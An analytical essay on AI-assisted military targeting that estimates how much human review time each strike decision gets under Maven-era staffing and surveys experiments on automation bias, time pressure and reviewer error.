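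It is less clear who had to approve the strikes. Moseley told Jehl and Schmitt that Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had to approve any planned raid likely to kill 30 or more civilians. Commanders proposed more than fifty such raids, and Rumsfeld approved them all. Staff had probably dropped the worst cases by then. A Central Command official told Human Rights Watch that staff had discarded or modified many high-risk aimpoints. Other officials told Jehl and Schmitt that time-sensitive raids were exempt from the rule. But Master Sergeant Douglas Frickey, the senior enlisted member of the estimators' team, told Stutz that reports on high-risk targets automatically went up the chain of command, as far as the defense secretary if necessary. Perhaps, for time-sensitive raids, the reports went up but nobody had to wait for an answer before striking.

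When the study came out, Central Command's spokesman, Major Pete Mitchell, replied in general terms that the military had used "extreme caution in a meticulous process" to choose targets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Notes Toll of Cluster Bombs, Strikes in Iraq*. In the remarks the newspaper printed, he did not dispute the fifty failures. The same week, General Richard Myers, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the vetting of targets "exquisite" when reporters asked about children killed in Afghanistan.

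Six months later, several senior military and intelligence officials confirmed to Jehl and Schmitt that the leadership strikes had broadly failed. Their confirmation is important because Marc Garlasco was a source for both accounts. He had run the Joint Staff's cell for high-value targets during the war before becoming a primary author of the Human Rights Watch study, so he knew the subject from the inside but could not independently confirm his own findings.

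The fifty strikes are a small part of the air war, and Human Rights Watch judged the rest much more favourably. It concluded that the process for estimating civilian harm had mostly worked well, especially for planned targets. Apart from deaths caused by cluster bombs, it found no civilian deaths directly related to air strikes on Iraqi forces in the field. The Air Force's statistics do not give results for the 102 missions against weapons of mass destruction, and inspectors later found no stockpiles of such weapons in Iraq.

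Blaming the cell for every failed strike would also be unfair. President Bush himself ordered the attack that opened the war, and the weak intelligence came from agencies far from Saudi Arabia. Some senior officers thought that leaders had moved on before the bombs arrived, in which case a faster process would have helped. Another officer called the locations "all just guesswork", and a faster process would only have meant acting on the guesses sooner. More staff would not necessarily have solved either problem. Someone with the time to ask how anybody knew who was holding the phone, and the power to cancel the strike, might have prevented some of the deaths.

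Nobody seems to have learned from the failed leadership strikes quickly enough to stop them. A senior Central Command official told Human Rights Watch that the process for assessing damage was "broken" because it could not keep up with the battlefield. The organisation believed that proper assessment would have shown well before the fiftieth strike that the attacks on leaders were ineffective.

The 2003 cell is therefore an odd standard for efficiency. In August 2003 an Air Force report on the war in Afghanistan found "no mechanism to measure performance" in time-sensitive targeting, and Human Rights Watch argued that the criticism applied equally to Iraq. If so, the cell's reputation probably rests on its speed and the impression it made on people who saw it work.

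### What the Army gained

The best defence of the claim concerns access to satellite data and has little to do with the number of staff. Probasco writes that without MSS, the Army's fire support elements (the groups that coordinate artillery and other fires) do not have easy access to images and data from commercial and military satellites. She quotes a news report that called direct access to satellite data for targeting "a Holy Grail for the Army".

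In 2003 the air component already had something similar. Lieutenant Colonel Gary Backes, one of the cell's coordinators, showed Orban how he could pick out a radar truck near Baghdad and bring up satellite photographs, maps and lists of available aircraft with a few clicks. But he was in an air operations centre, with 80 reconnaissance aircraft supporting the campaign and analysts on call at several other bases. Twenty soldiers in an Army corps can now search satellite images and send a target to a rocket launcher, which a much larger Army cell would previously have struggled to do. The gain is smaller than a comparison with two thousand people suggests, but probably larger than a comparison with 25 would imply.

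The software may also have saved labour outside the cell. Hudson needed months of study to recognise one new missile system on one airfield. A computer-vision model can search pictures of every airfield, so that an analyst can concentrate on the few that look unusual. If MSS took over even part of this searching, it could have replaced the work of many people who are not counted in either the 25 or the twenty. The saving was quite possibly large, but Probasco's report has no figures from which to estimate it.

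Access to the data can also improve review. In 2003, officers who could not see the target had to refuse a pilot's request or take it on trust. The merged feeds in MSS can show reviewers the target, which improves each check if they have time to look. Better access would probably not have made the leadership strikes succeed, since Human Rights Watch judged that satellite imagery had been of little or no use in finding the leaders.

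## How much human time each decision gets

A clear view of the target helps reviewers only if they have time to look at it. The simplest measure of that time is person-minutes per decision, which is the number of staff on duty times the minutes each works, divided by the number of decisions they make. Ten people who together make 50 decisions in an hour have 600 person-minutes, or 12 for each decision.

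The result is an upper limit on checking time, because it counts every minute on duty, including time staff spend briefing the commander, talking to firing units and handing over to the next shift. The measure also covers only the quantity of attention. Bateman and Manson (2026), in *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine*, discuss a case from before Project Maven in which five people watched drone video on one screen all day and still missed a lot, although they had five person-minutes for every minute of video. A low figure is therefore more informative than a high one, because ample time does not guarantee a good check, but too little time rules one out. Nobody can settle in ten seconds what an object is, whether the picture is current, whether the strike is lawful, what harm civilians may suffer and whether the weapon is suitable.

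Person-minutes also differ from elapsed time. Three people who each study a case for two minutes spend six person-minutes on it, whether they look at it together or one after another over an afternoon.

### From a thousand decisions an hour to seventy targets a day

The best-known rate is one thousand decisions an hour, which Probasco describes as a vision of army leaders. A cell of twenty people working at that rate would have 1,200 person-minutes an hour, or 72 person-seconds for each decision. If that time were split evenly among the five questions a reviewer has to answer, each question would get about 14 person-seconds.

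A commander who approved all thousand decisions alone in an hour would have 3.6 seconds for each. Vision of Humanity gives the same figure, "one every 3.6 seconds", as the pace of the whole system. That pace is correct, but it equals the time available for each decision only if one person makes them all. Twenty people working in parallel could each take 72 seconds per decision and still finish a thousand in an hour.

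They could do so only if each of them could handle any case. If the shift's only lawyer reviews every target, each legal check gets 3.6 seconds, and the lawyer's nineteen colleagues can't help, even though they have time to spare.

Probasco's wording also fits a wide range of workloads. If her twenty people are the whole cell, two twelve-hour shifts would put ten on duty and cut the time to 36 person-seconds per decision. But if ten headquarters, each with a cell of twenty on duty, shared the thousand decisions, each decision would get 12 person-minutes, which would be fast but not absurd for dynamic targets.

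Sources differ on what the daily capacities of 1,000 targets with computer vision and 5,000 with language models measure. GZERO Media's summary says the system can "process" that many. Manson (2026), in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an excerpt from her book, writes that the United States can hit that many, up from fewer than a hundred before. The difference matters because a count of processed targets can include ones that staff rejected, while a count of targets hit includes only those that passed every check anyone made.

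After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the corps used Maven to find possible targets and passed them to the Ukrainians. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that the corps shared 70 on some days and 267 on its record day.

The table applies each rate to the same three staffing levels. The daily rows assume the same number of people are on duty at every hour.

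| Rate | Twenty on duty | Ten on duty | One approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 decisions an hour (army leaders' goal) | 72 seconds | 36 seconds | 3.6 seconds |
| 5,000 targets a day (capacity with language models) | 5.8 minutes | 2.9 minutes | 17 seconds |
| 1,000 targets a day (capacity with computer vision) | 29 minutes | 14 minutes | 86 seconds |
| 267 targets a day (record day for Ukraine) | 1.8 hours | 54 minutes | 5.4 minutes |
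| 70 targets a day (some days for Ukraine) | 6.9 hours | 3.4 hours | 21 minutes |

The hourly goal is far more demanding than the daily figures, since a thousand targets an hour would come to 24,000 a day. The Ukrainian rows suggest more time for each decision, but they count only the targets that the corps passed on. Its staff must have reviewed and rejected many other detections, and nobody has published how many, or how many people reviewed them. The Ukrainians also decided whether to fire, which added another check. Even so, it is hard to argue from the record that twenty people were already deciding on targets in a minute each in 2022. The rate on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran was about a thousand targets a day.

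### One officer at eighty an hour

The most concrete figure for a single person comes from Bloomberg, which reported in February 2024 that one officer could get through 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That is 45 seconds per target instead of 120.

An officer without Maven may have spent the missing 75 seconds opening files in separate programs and copying coordinates rather than reviewing the target. Only 45 of the original 120 seconds remain, so the examination must have become shorter if it used to take more than 45 seconds, but may have become longer if it took less. Bloomberg's comparison does not show how long it used to take.

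Some evidence suggests that the officer did not use the 45 seconds for careful study. Kraus quotes a passage in which an officer, probably the same one, describes rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." According to GZERO Media, Manson said that an artillery targeter who worked this way had begun as a sceptic and could see little of why the machine had flagged each target. More time would not have helped him understand a flag unless he could also open the evidence behind it.

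The officer's two rates can be used to estimate how many people the army leaders' goal would require. At 80 targets an hour with the software, 13 people could get through a thousand targets in an hour, which would leave 7 members of a 20-person cell for everything else. At 30 an hour without it, the same work would take 34 people. The cell could therefore meet the goal only with the software, and only if one person looks at each target once. A second look at every target would raise the number needed to 25, five more than the cell has.

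### Triage

A sensible staff would spend more time on some decisions than on others. Most detections may be easy to dismiss, such as a box around a farm truck or a vehicle that the cell has already struck, and the thousand decisions in Probasco's account include dismissals. Dismissals must have been very common early on. Kraus reports that more than half of the detections were wrong when special operators first tried Maven's algorithms in Somalia.

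If the cell of twenty dismisses 900 of its 1,000 candidates and spends ten person-seconds on each, the dismissals take 9,000 of the 72,000 person-seconds in the hour. That leaves 63,000 for the other 100 targets, or ten and a half person-minutes each. This is almost nine times the 72 seconds that an even split gives, and a respectable amount of attention for a fleeting target. Anyone who cites 72 seconds as proof that review is impossible has to explain why the staff would not divide their time this way.

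The ten minutes depend on several assumptions, and changing any one of them makes a large difference:

- Ten seconds is enough to dismiss a target correctly. A wrong dismissal can leave a missile launcher free to fire on friendly troops, so a conscientious analyst will sometimes want longer. If dismissals take a minute on average, the 100 survivors get three minutes each.

- Only one candidate in ten survives. If half of them do, each survivor gets a little over two minutes. This means that a more accurate algorithm, which produces fewer obvious mistakes, also saves reviewers less time through triage. (It may of course give them less to worry about in each case.)

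- All twenty are on duty and free to check targets. With ten people, each survivor gets four and a half minutes.

- The work can be shared out. If one lawyer or one commander has to consider all 100 survivors, that person has 36 seconds for each, however much time everyone else has.

Modest changes can together eliminate the gain. With ten people on duty, 30 seconds for each dismissal and 200 survivors, each survivor gets one minute of review. That is less than the 72 seconds per case that twenty people would have if they split their time evenly across all cases.

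A cell could also set the software to hide every target below a chosen confidence level. Staff could then spend all their time on the remaining targets, but nobody would review the decisions to dismiss the hidden ones.

### Why a queue shortens the check

Hourly averages can also be misleading, because targets in combat are more likely to arrive in bursts than at a steady pace. A reviewer who has enough time on average may still have a long queue.

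Suppose one reviewer, perhaps the only lawyer on the shift, needs five minutes for a typical case and can therefore finish 12 an hour. If λ cases arrive per hour and the reviewer can finish μ per hour, the standard formula for the average wait in hours is λ / (μ(μ − λ)). With ten arrivals an hour, the wait is 10 / (12 × 2) hours, or 25 minutes. With 11, it is 55 minutes. With 12, the queue keeps growing as long as cases arrive at that rate.

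The formula assumes that cases arrive at random and that some take much longer than others. If every check took exactly five minutes, the waits would halve to about 13 and 28 minutes, by which time a vehicle parked beside a road may well have left.

The headquarters can respond by refusing cases, losing targets, adding reviewers or shortening the check. A shorter check reduces the wait sharply. At 11 arrivals an hour, cutting the average check from five minutes to four reduces the average wait from 55 minutes to 11. A reviewer who saves a minute by not opening one more image sees the queue shrink almost at once, but the harm from skipping that image may not become apparent until a strike goes wrong.

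A second reviewer would work even better. Two people sharing the same 11 cases an hour could keep the five-minute check, and the average wait would fall to about 80 seconds. But each would be busy less than half the time, so the second position would look unnecessary to an official looking for savings. A headquarters that matches its staff to the average workload removes the spare capacity that protects the length of the check, even if no one decides that checks should be shorter.

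Faster software elsewhere in the process adds to the pressure to shorten human checks. When the corps took 743 minutes to pass a target's data to the shooter, a five-minute check would have added less than 1 percent to the total. Now that the transfer takes less than a minute, the same check would account for more than four-fifths of the total, which makes it the obvious place to look for further time savings. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) lists pressure for further cuts in time and people among the risks of decision-support systems. It notes that AI does not speed up every step equally, and that leaders who see information move quickly may underestimate how many people and how much time a difficult judgement needs.

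### Whether the software frees time for review

The opposing case is that these calculations start from the wrong place. Old staffs were large because they spent their days collecting information, and software that collects it for them gives a small staff more time to think. The argument has four steps:

1. Before the software, staff spent most of their time gathering data.
2. The software now does the gathering and creates little new work.
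3. The freed time stays with the people who check targets.
4. They spend it on checking the machine's recommendations.

The main evidence for the claim about gathering is Drew Cukor's estimate, quoted by CSIS, that 97 percent of the time goes to gathering and 3 percent to analysis. Cukor was speaking loosely about intelligence work in general and did not describe a time study.

Cukor's experience does make the direction of the estimate credible. Kraus recounts that early in the Afghan war, Cukor kept the names of al-Qaeda targets in Excel tables and drew the links between people in PowerPoint. When US forces in Afghanistan began using Palantir's data platform in 2011, they learned that they had raided one location at least 20 times. The information already existed, but staff had had no practical way to combine it.

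If Cukor's estimate applied to the officer in Bloomberg's report, only 3.6 of the original 120 seconds would have been analysis. Spending even five of the 45 seconds with Maven looking at the target would then mean more time on review, although the total time fell by more than half. The estimate may not fit that officer's job, but it shows how review time can increase even when the whole process gets faster.

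Software also creates work. Manson told Tech Policy Press that the first algorithms in Somalia assessed each frame of video separately, so their detections flickered on and off and distracted the analysts, who soon stopped using them. The project then had to send someone to work alongside the analysts and help tune the display. But during a later raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen. The models have improved a great deal since then, and it is now fairly safe to say that they save more work than they create when used to search images.

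#### Which headcount to use

Whether a smaller staff has more time for analysis than the one it replaced depends on how large the old staff was. Suppose the software does all the gathering and the twenty remaining people spend all their time on analysis. If the old staff had 2,000 people who spent 3 percent of their time on analysis, they provided the equivalent of 60 full-time analysts, and the twenty provide a third of that. If the old staff had only 25 people, also spending 3 percent of their time on analysis, they provided the equivalent of 0.75 full-time analysts, and the twenty provide about 27 times as much.

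Errors in Cukor's estimate are unlikely to reverse either result. The twenty would have more time for analysis than a staff of 2,000 only if analysis took up less than 1 percent of the old staff's time, and less than a cell of 25 only if it took up more than 80 percent. If the share was exactly 3 percent, the twenty would have as much time for analysis as an old staff of about 667.

The smaller headcount is much better for this purpose, because 3 percent of a tanker planner's day should not count as target analysis. Analysts at other bases did contribute, but more than 600 of them would have had to work full time on the cell's targets for the old arrangement to match the twenty at Cukor's rate. A fair comparison would then have to add the corps's outside analysts too.

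The argument that AI frees time for review holds under the comparison with 25 people, which is the more accurate count. That comparison shows a small saving in staff and a large gain in analysis. The argument fails under the comparison with two thousand people, which advocates of the software usually quote. That comparison makes the saving in labour look enormous, but combined with Cukor's estimate, it implies that the total time for analysis fell by at least two-thirds.

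The same reasoning limits staff cuts at any other headquarters. If analysis took up 3 percent of the old staff's time, a headquarters can cut at most 97 percent of its staff without reducing the total time spent on analysis, and only if software does everything else. Going from 2,000 people to 20 is a 99 percent cut, which exceeds that limit. Joseph O'Callaghan's ratio for planning a campaign, which Hvylya reported, amounts to a 90 percent cut. On Cukor's estimate, the remaining tenth would need to spend only 30 percent of their time on analysis to match the old total, although the balance between gathering and analysis may be different in planning.

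#### Where the freed time goes

Total analysis time can increase while the time for each decision falls, if the number of decisions rises faster. The 2003 cell handled 842 missions in 30 days. If 25 people were on duty at all times and spent 3 percent of their time on analysis, each mission got about 38 person-minutes of it. Twenty people on duty at all times, doing only analysis, could give the same amount to about 750 targets a day, or 31 an hour. Above that rate, each target would get less analysis time than a mission did in 2003, despite the time the software saved.

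This break-even rate is probably too low, because the 842 missions exclude targets that the cell examined and dropped. If the cell dropped nine targets for every one it attacked, each decision got less than four minutes, and the twenty would have more time per decision than that until they reached about 7,500 decisions a day. The capacity of 5,000 a day lies between the two break-even rates. At a thousand decisions an hour, the time for each would fall below the 2003 level under either assumption.

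Commanders can also use the time saved to cut staff. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe how a decision-support system might help schedule aircraft. They write in one sentence that staff freed from the mechanics could focus on "oversight and review" and that overall manpower would fall. Both can happen if the software saves enough time, but each saved hour can go to only one of them. If the software saves a ten-person team 80 hours in a day and the headquarters removes eight people who each worked ten hours, no saved time is left for review. A plan for both benefits should specify how many of the saved hours go to each.

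The military could probably measure how much time each decision gets. Manson told Tech Policy Press that judging whether staff vet decisions adequately would require the military to disclose how long each one takes and how many sources support each target. She also said people had argued to her that these systems can improve accountability because they tag every piece of data, which lets investigators trace it. If the tags include times, the Pentagon could work out how long a reviewer had a target open and how often anyone rejected one. It has not published such figures.

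The last step in the argument, that people will spend the freed time checking the machine, is the weakest. Cukor's 3 percent was for analysis, which covers more than review. An analyst who uses a spare hour to find ten more targets is doing analysis but adds to the queue for review. The software also now does some of the analysis. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes commanders using Maven with Claude to generate lists of targets and rank them by strategic importance. Ranking by importance requires judgement, so the people who used to do it may have lost some of their analytical work as well as their clerical work.

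Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who favour wider use of these systems, accept that staff may not spend the time they save on checking. They write that a decision-support system should make it easier to double-check information, but that staff may put less effort into checking if they believe the system has already cross-checked everything.

### Which of the old steps were also checks

The argument that AI frees staff time assumes that gathering data is pure overhead. Some of that work may have helped with review, because a person who handles a target for one purpose can notice something wrong with it.

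Manson gives the best public account of how many points in the process used to involve people. She told Tech Policy Press that the developers of MSS counted six in a decision cycle that could end in a strike. With the software, computers were replacing people at three of these points, and the human role was becoming supervisory at a fourth. People presumably worked much as before at the other two. She said people still made the final decision to strike. Her description rests on reporting from 2023 and 2024, so the division may have changed.

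She did not name the six points in that interview, and the effect on review depends heavily on which ones the computers took over.

Automating image searches probably helps more than it hurts, provided that reviewers can zoom out and have time to do it. There were never enough analysts to search most of the images, and those who did search missed things. But an analyst who searches a whole image sees a vehicle's surroundings and might notice a playground next to it, while one who receives an image with a box already marked around the vehicle is more likely to look only inside the box.

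Moving data between systems is a harder case. Probasco describes the manual process as full of inefficiencies and potential for error, and a person who retypes coordinates can get them wrong. The same person might also notice that a report is three weeks old, or ask why a supposed launcher is in the middle of a town. Manson recalls a 2001 strike in Afghanistan that illustrates both possibilities. The battery ran out in the device US forces were using to call in the attack. When the device came back on, it had replaced the enemy's coordinates with its own, and the weapon hit the Americans who had called for it.

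People handled those coordinates, and nobody stopped the strike. A manual step is a check only if the person doing it knows what to look for and has a reason to look. Software could do better with this particular error, because MSS shows friendly forces and targets on the same map and could in principle warn that a target's coordinates matched the position of a friendly unit. Removing a manual step need not weaken review if the developers first identify the mistakes people used to catch there and build a test for each, although mistakes that nobody thought to write down are the most likely to get through.

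Ranking targets and choosing weapons involve more judgement. An officer ranking targets must consider why each is worth attacking, and may realise that the reason no longer applies. A specialist choosing the weapon has to think about what else it might damage. If they are given a finished ranking and a recommended weapon, they can still ask these questions, but they no longer have to ask them to finish the task. Automation seems most likely to remove a check unintentionally at these steps.

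Average person-minutes per target can also hide how unevenly a supervisor's time is spent. A person who approves each target gives every one at least a moment, but a supervisor who watches a stream of targets and steps in when something looks wrong may spend almost all their time on a few and none on most. The formula would produce the same average for both.

Palantir's software can already reduce the human part further. Rozouvan's *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* reports, from conversations with company representatives in May 2026, that parts of the process can be automated so that a person approves a target and the system connects the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targets and passed them on with a phone or tablet. A soldier with one target in view may have plenty of time to consider it, but an officer at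 a headquarters who approved a thousand an hour this way would have 3.6 seconds for each, which would be the only human time spent on that target unless someone had vetted it beforehand.

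## How reliably people check a machine under time pressure

A reviewer who has ten minutes to check a target can still approve the wrong one. For decades, psychologists have studied how people supervise automatic systems, first in cockpits and later in hospitals, and several teams have recently run similar experiments on military decisions. People followed fewer than one in ten wrong recommendations in some experiments and most of them in others.

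### Automation bias, complacency and vigilance

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the absence of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. It leads to errors of commission, when people act on a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, when they fail to act because the machine raised no alert. Complacency is the habit of monitoring a system too little because it has usually worked. Loss of vigilance means that people become worse at noticing rare events the longer they watch for them, even without a machine's help.

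If the vehicle by the road is really a fuel truck that the software has labelled a missile launcher, an analyst could miss the error in three ways. A tired analyst in the eleventh hour of a shift may look straight at the fuel hose and not notice it. A complacent analyst doesn't open the second picture, because the last two hundred labels were right. An analyst with automation bias opens it, sees the hose and accepts the label anyway. All three mistakes look the same from the outside, but they need different remedies. A fresh shift relieves tiredness but does little for complacency, because the new analysts have also learned that the labels are usually right.

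In a 1999 flight-simulator study by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, some participants had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions, and others had only the instruments. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. Participants without it did better at monitoring, because those who had it made errors of omission (missing events it failed to announce) and errors of commission (following its recommendations when accurate instruments in front of them contradicted it).

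People also make the opposite mistake, which researchers call algorithm aversion. They reject a machine's advice even when they have good evidence that it is more reliable than their own judgement.

### Experiments on military decisions

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), the largest experiment on a military task, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Respondents had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. They did so 23 percent of the time. With AI advice, the estimated chance of changing was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount and 16 percent for those with the most. These figures measure how often people deferred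 to the advice, not how often they erred, because a change could correct a mistake or create one.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the task with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, using only the easier rounds, in which a careful person could see the right answer. When the AI's advice was wrong, their statistical model puts the chance of switching to it at about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public. (Their headline figures of 3.9 and 9.0 percent are lower because they also count trials in which the advice was right.)

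That is encouraging, but a difference in skill weakens the comparison. The public got only 52 percent of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance, while the cadets got 77 percent. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The analysis adjusts for practice scores, but the two groups may still have approached the task differently.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, and conclude that aversion is much more common than automation bias. This is doubtful, because they defined following the advice as switching to it, and their totals are close to the number of easy rounds with any AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 of the conditions is about 524, and they report 516). The totals therefore seem to include people who had no reason to switch because they already had the right answer. If so, much of the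 45 percent is agreement. The 8 and 18 percent would also be too low, because some people who never switched had agreed with the wrong advice from the start.

In both surveys, people committed to an answer before they saw the recommendation. An analyst using MSS sees the software's yellow box first, which gives the software more influence. The cadets also spent a median of only 12 minutes on the whole survey, so the results are little evidence of how well analysts check boxes late in a shift.

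The best evidence against automation bias is "Black Box Warfare", a study that tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real AI targeting system (abstract quoted in Schneier 2026, *AI for Military Support*). *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky 2026), by one of the study's researchers, reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information removed the difference. The team found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

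This seriously challenges the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever the machine proposes. But the comparison is between two sources of advice, and people could distrust software more than officers while still missing most of the software's mistakes. The extra detail raised approval of the software's recommendations to the level for human ones, but it's unclear whether this reflected better judgement, because that depends on whether the recommendations deserved approval.

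*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* reports two simulations in which participants identified enemies and civilian allies, then heard a robot agree or disagree at random. The random advice lowered their accuracy by about 20 percent. They were less willing to reverse a judgement that someone was a civilian than one that someone was an enemy, which fits the Israeli finding that people become more careful as the harm grows.

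### What time limits change

Unlike these experiments, *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) isolated the effect of time. Its 129 participants had to decide whether two photographs, shown for two, five or ten seconds, were of the same person. They gave an initial answer, saw the answer of a simulated face-recognition system, and then gave a final answer. They knew the system was right 92.3 percent of the time.

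With two seconds to look, people were right about 63 percent of the time on their own and 78 percent after seeing the system's verdict. With ten seconds, the figures were about 68 and 80 percent. The system helped more when people had less time, and they also changed their answers more often then (17.7 percent of trials against 14.8). But even with ten seconds, they did much worse than the system alone, which was right 92.3 percent of the time.

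When the system was wrong, its verdict reduced people's accuracy by 44 percent of its starting value in the two-second condition, 45 percent in the five-second condition and 31 percent in the ten-second condition. These differences were not statistically significant, and the system made only two errors in each condition, so the experiment cannot show whether time pressure makes people accept more errors. People's confidence in their first answer had a clearer effect. They switched to the system's wrong answer 33 percent of the time if their first answer was a guess, but only 7 percent of the time if they had been definite.

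Participants saw the verdict only after the photographs had disappeared, so they had to compare it with their memory of the images. An analyst who can reopen the image should do better, if the queue leaves enough time to do so.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Half the images had a time limit. Overall, the AI made the experts more accurate. In about 7 percent of cases, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice. The time limit did not make this more frequent, but it made those errors larger, because the experts moved further towards the AI's estimate.

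Earlier research is split. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people relied more on automation when time was short and another in which they relied on it less. The safest reading is that time pressure worsens people's own judgement and often leads them to give the machine's answer more weight. Relying more on the machine helps if it is generally accurate, but hurts when it is wrong, and review is meant to catch those errors.

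Workload has a clearer effect than time pressure. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* measured how well people resolved problems that an automatic system had missed. They were 1.75 times less likely to resolve such a problem for each point their workload rose above their own average, and 1.4 times less likely for each point of extra fatigue. If a cell of twenty takes on more targets, every member's workload rises, even if the average time per target stays the same.

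### Mistakes that look finished

Plausible errors are hard to catch even without time pressure. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people wrote short programs with an AI coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden defect but passed the automatic checks. The researchers had warned participants that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants moved on once the code had passed and they were satisfied with it.

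Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects. In 79 percent of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at four or five out of five. They spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. They must have spent some of the extra five minutes on repairs, so the gap overstates how much longer they spent looking. Still, those who missed defects had evidently decided they had looked enough. A headquarters that guaranteed ten minutes for each target could not assume that reviewers would use the full time.

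Advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of the defects and beginners fixed 17 percent, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Radiologists show the same pattern more starkly. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 percent and 20 percent correctly.

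The artillery targeter who ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" may have gone through something similar, since his early scepticism had faded by then. The first flags were presumably correct. Manson did not tell GZERO Media how many wrong targets the targeter accepted, and if nearly all the flags were right, his fast clicking may have done little harm that day.

Laboratory studies may exaggerate automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online participants with no stake in the answer. All four that did not find it used specialists doing tasks like their own, and when studies of that kind did find a bias, it was much weaker. Soldiers who may kill someone by mistake have a strong reason to check carefully. However, Dratsch's radiologists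 showed the bias even though they were specialists and nearly a third of the later suggestions they saw were wrong.

### How many errors get through

The damage from imperfect review depends heavily on how rare real targets are. Suppose the software examines 10,000 objects, of which 100 are real targets. If it flags 90 percent of the real targets and 2 percent of the other 9,900 objects, it produces 90 true flags and 198 false ones, so more than two-thirds of its flags are wrong.

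If reviewers accept all the true flags, the outcome depends on how many of the false ones they also accept:

| Share of false flags accepted | False targets approved | Share of approved targets that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 20 | 18 percent |
| 50 percent | 99 | 52 percent |
| 100 percent (clicking "accept" every time) | 198 | 69 percent |

Fairly careful reviewers, who catch nine in ten false flags, still approve 20 false targets, and reviewers who catch only half approve more false targets than real ones. The ten real targets the software missed are among the 9,712 objects it never flagged, where nobody is likely to look.

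The same detector would seem much better in a place full of targets. If 1,000 of the 10,000 objects were real, it would produce 900 true flags and 180 false ones, so only one flag in six would be wrong. A success rate from a training range with many vehicles is therefore a poor predictor of the success rate in a city with a few launchers and thousands of trucks.

A better detector can prevent more mistaken approvals than better reviewers can. If the false-alarm rate fell from 2 percent to 0.1 percent, there would be about 10 false flags instead of 198. Reviewers who accepted all of them would approve 10 false targets, half as many as the careful reviewers did with the worse detector. This is the best argument for focusing more on the software than on review. But people check accurate systems less well. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found more automation-bias errors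 with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied. The errors that remain in a good system are also likely to be the most convincing.

#### Maven's accuracy

The published figures for Maven are old and cannot be used directly in this calculation. Tech Brew reports that in US military testing, as of 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with about 84 percent for human analysts. A single percentage combines missed targets with false alarms, and the score depends on the test images. Manson recalled in her conversation with Bateman that when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the algorithms were not adapted to snow or tanks. The Americans gathered more satellite images and asked technology companies to retrain the algorithms overnight.

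The Pentagon does not seem to have published a later comparison. Computer vision has improved a lot since 2024, so the 60 percent figure should be treated as out of date.

A headquarters can't tell its reviewers how much to defer to the machine unless it knows whether the machine has since become more accurate than the analysts. If the software is right 60 percent of the time and the analyst 84 percent, an analyst who defers to it makes the result worse. In the face-matching experiment, the system was right 92 percent of the time and people about 65 percent, and people made the result worse by overruling it. Whether the machine is more accurate may also depend on the target and the setting, such as tanks in a desert or vans in a town.

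### People without machines also err

Supporters of AI-enabled targeting can fairly reply that human judgement was never a very high standard. Analysts who are right 84 percent of the time are wrong about one time in six. In the studies that Hua and colleagues review, the average person gets 20 to 30 percent of matches wrong when comparing unfamiliar faces in good conditions, and experienced professionals sometimes do no better than novices. In *Examining cognition in action*, active-duty US infantry soldiers in a simulated drill had to shoot at some targets and hold fire at others, and they wrongly fired roughly 20 to 30 percent of the time.

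People can also die when operators distrust a machine that is correct. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* tested how well people detected undersea threats in a sonar-like task, with and without software that pointed out possible threats. The software did not improve performance when people were alert, but with it, their detection did not get worse as they tired. Tired people did become more confident in their false alarms, which is worrying for a night shift that has to decide which cases need a second opinion.

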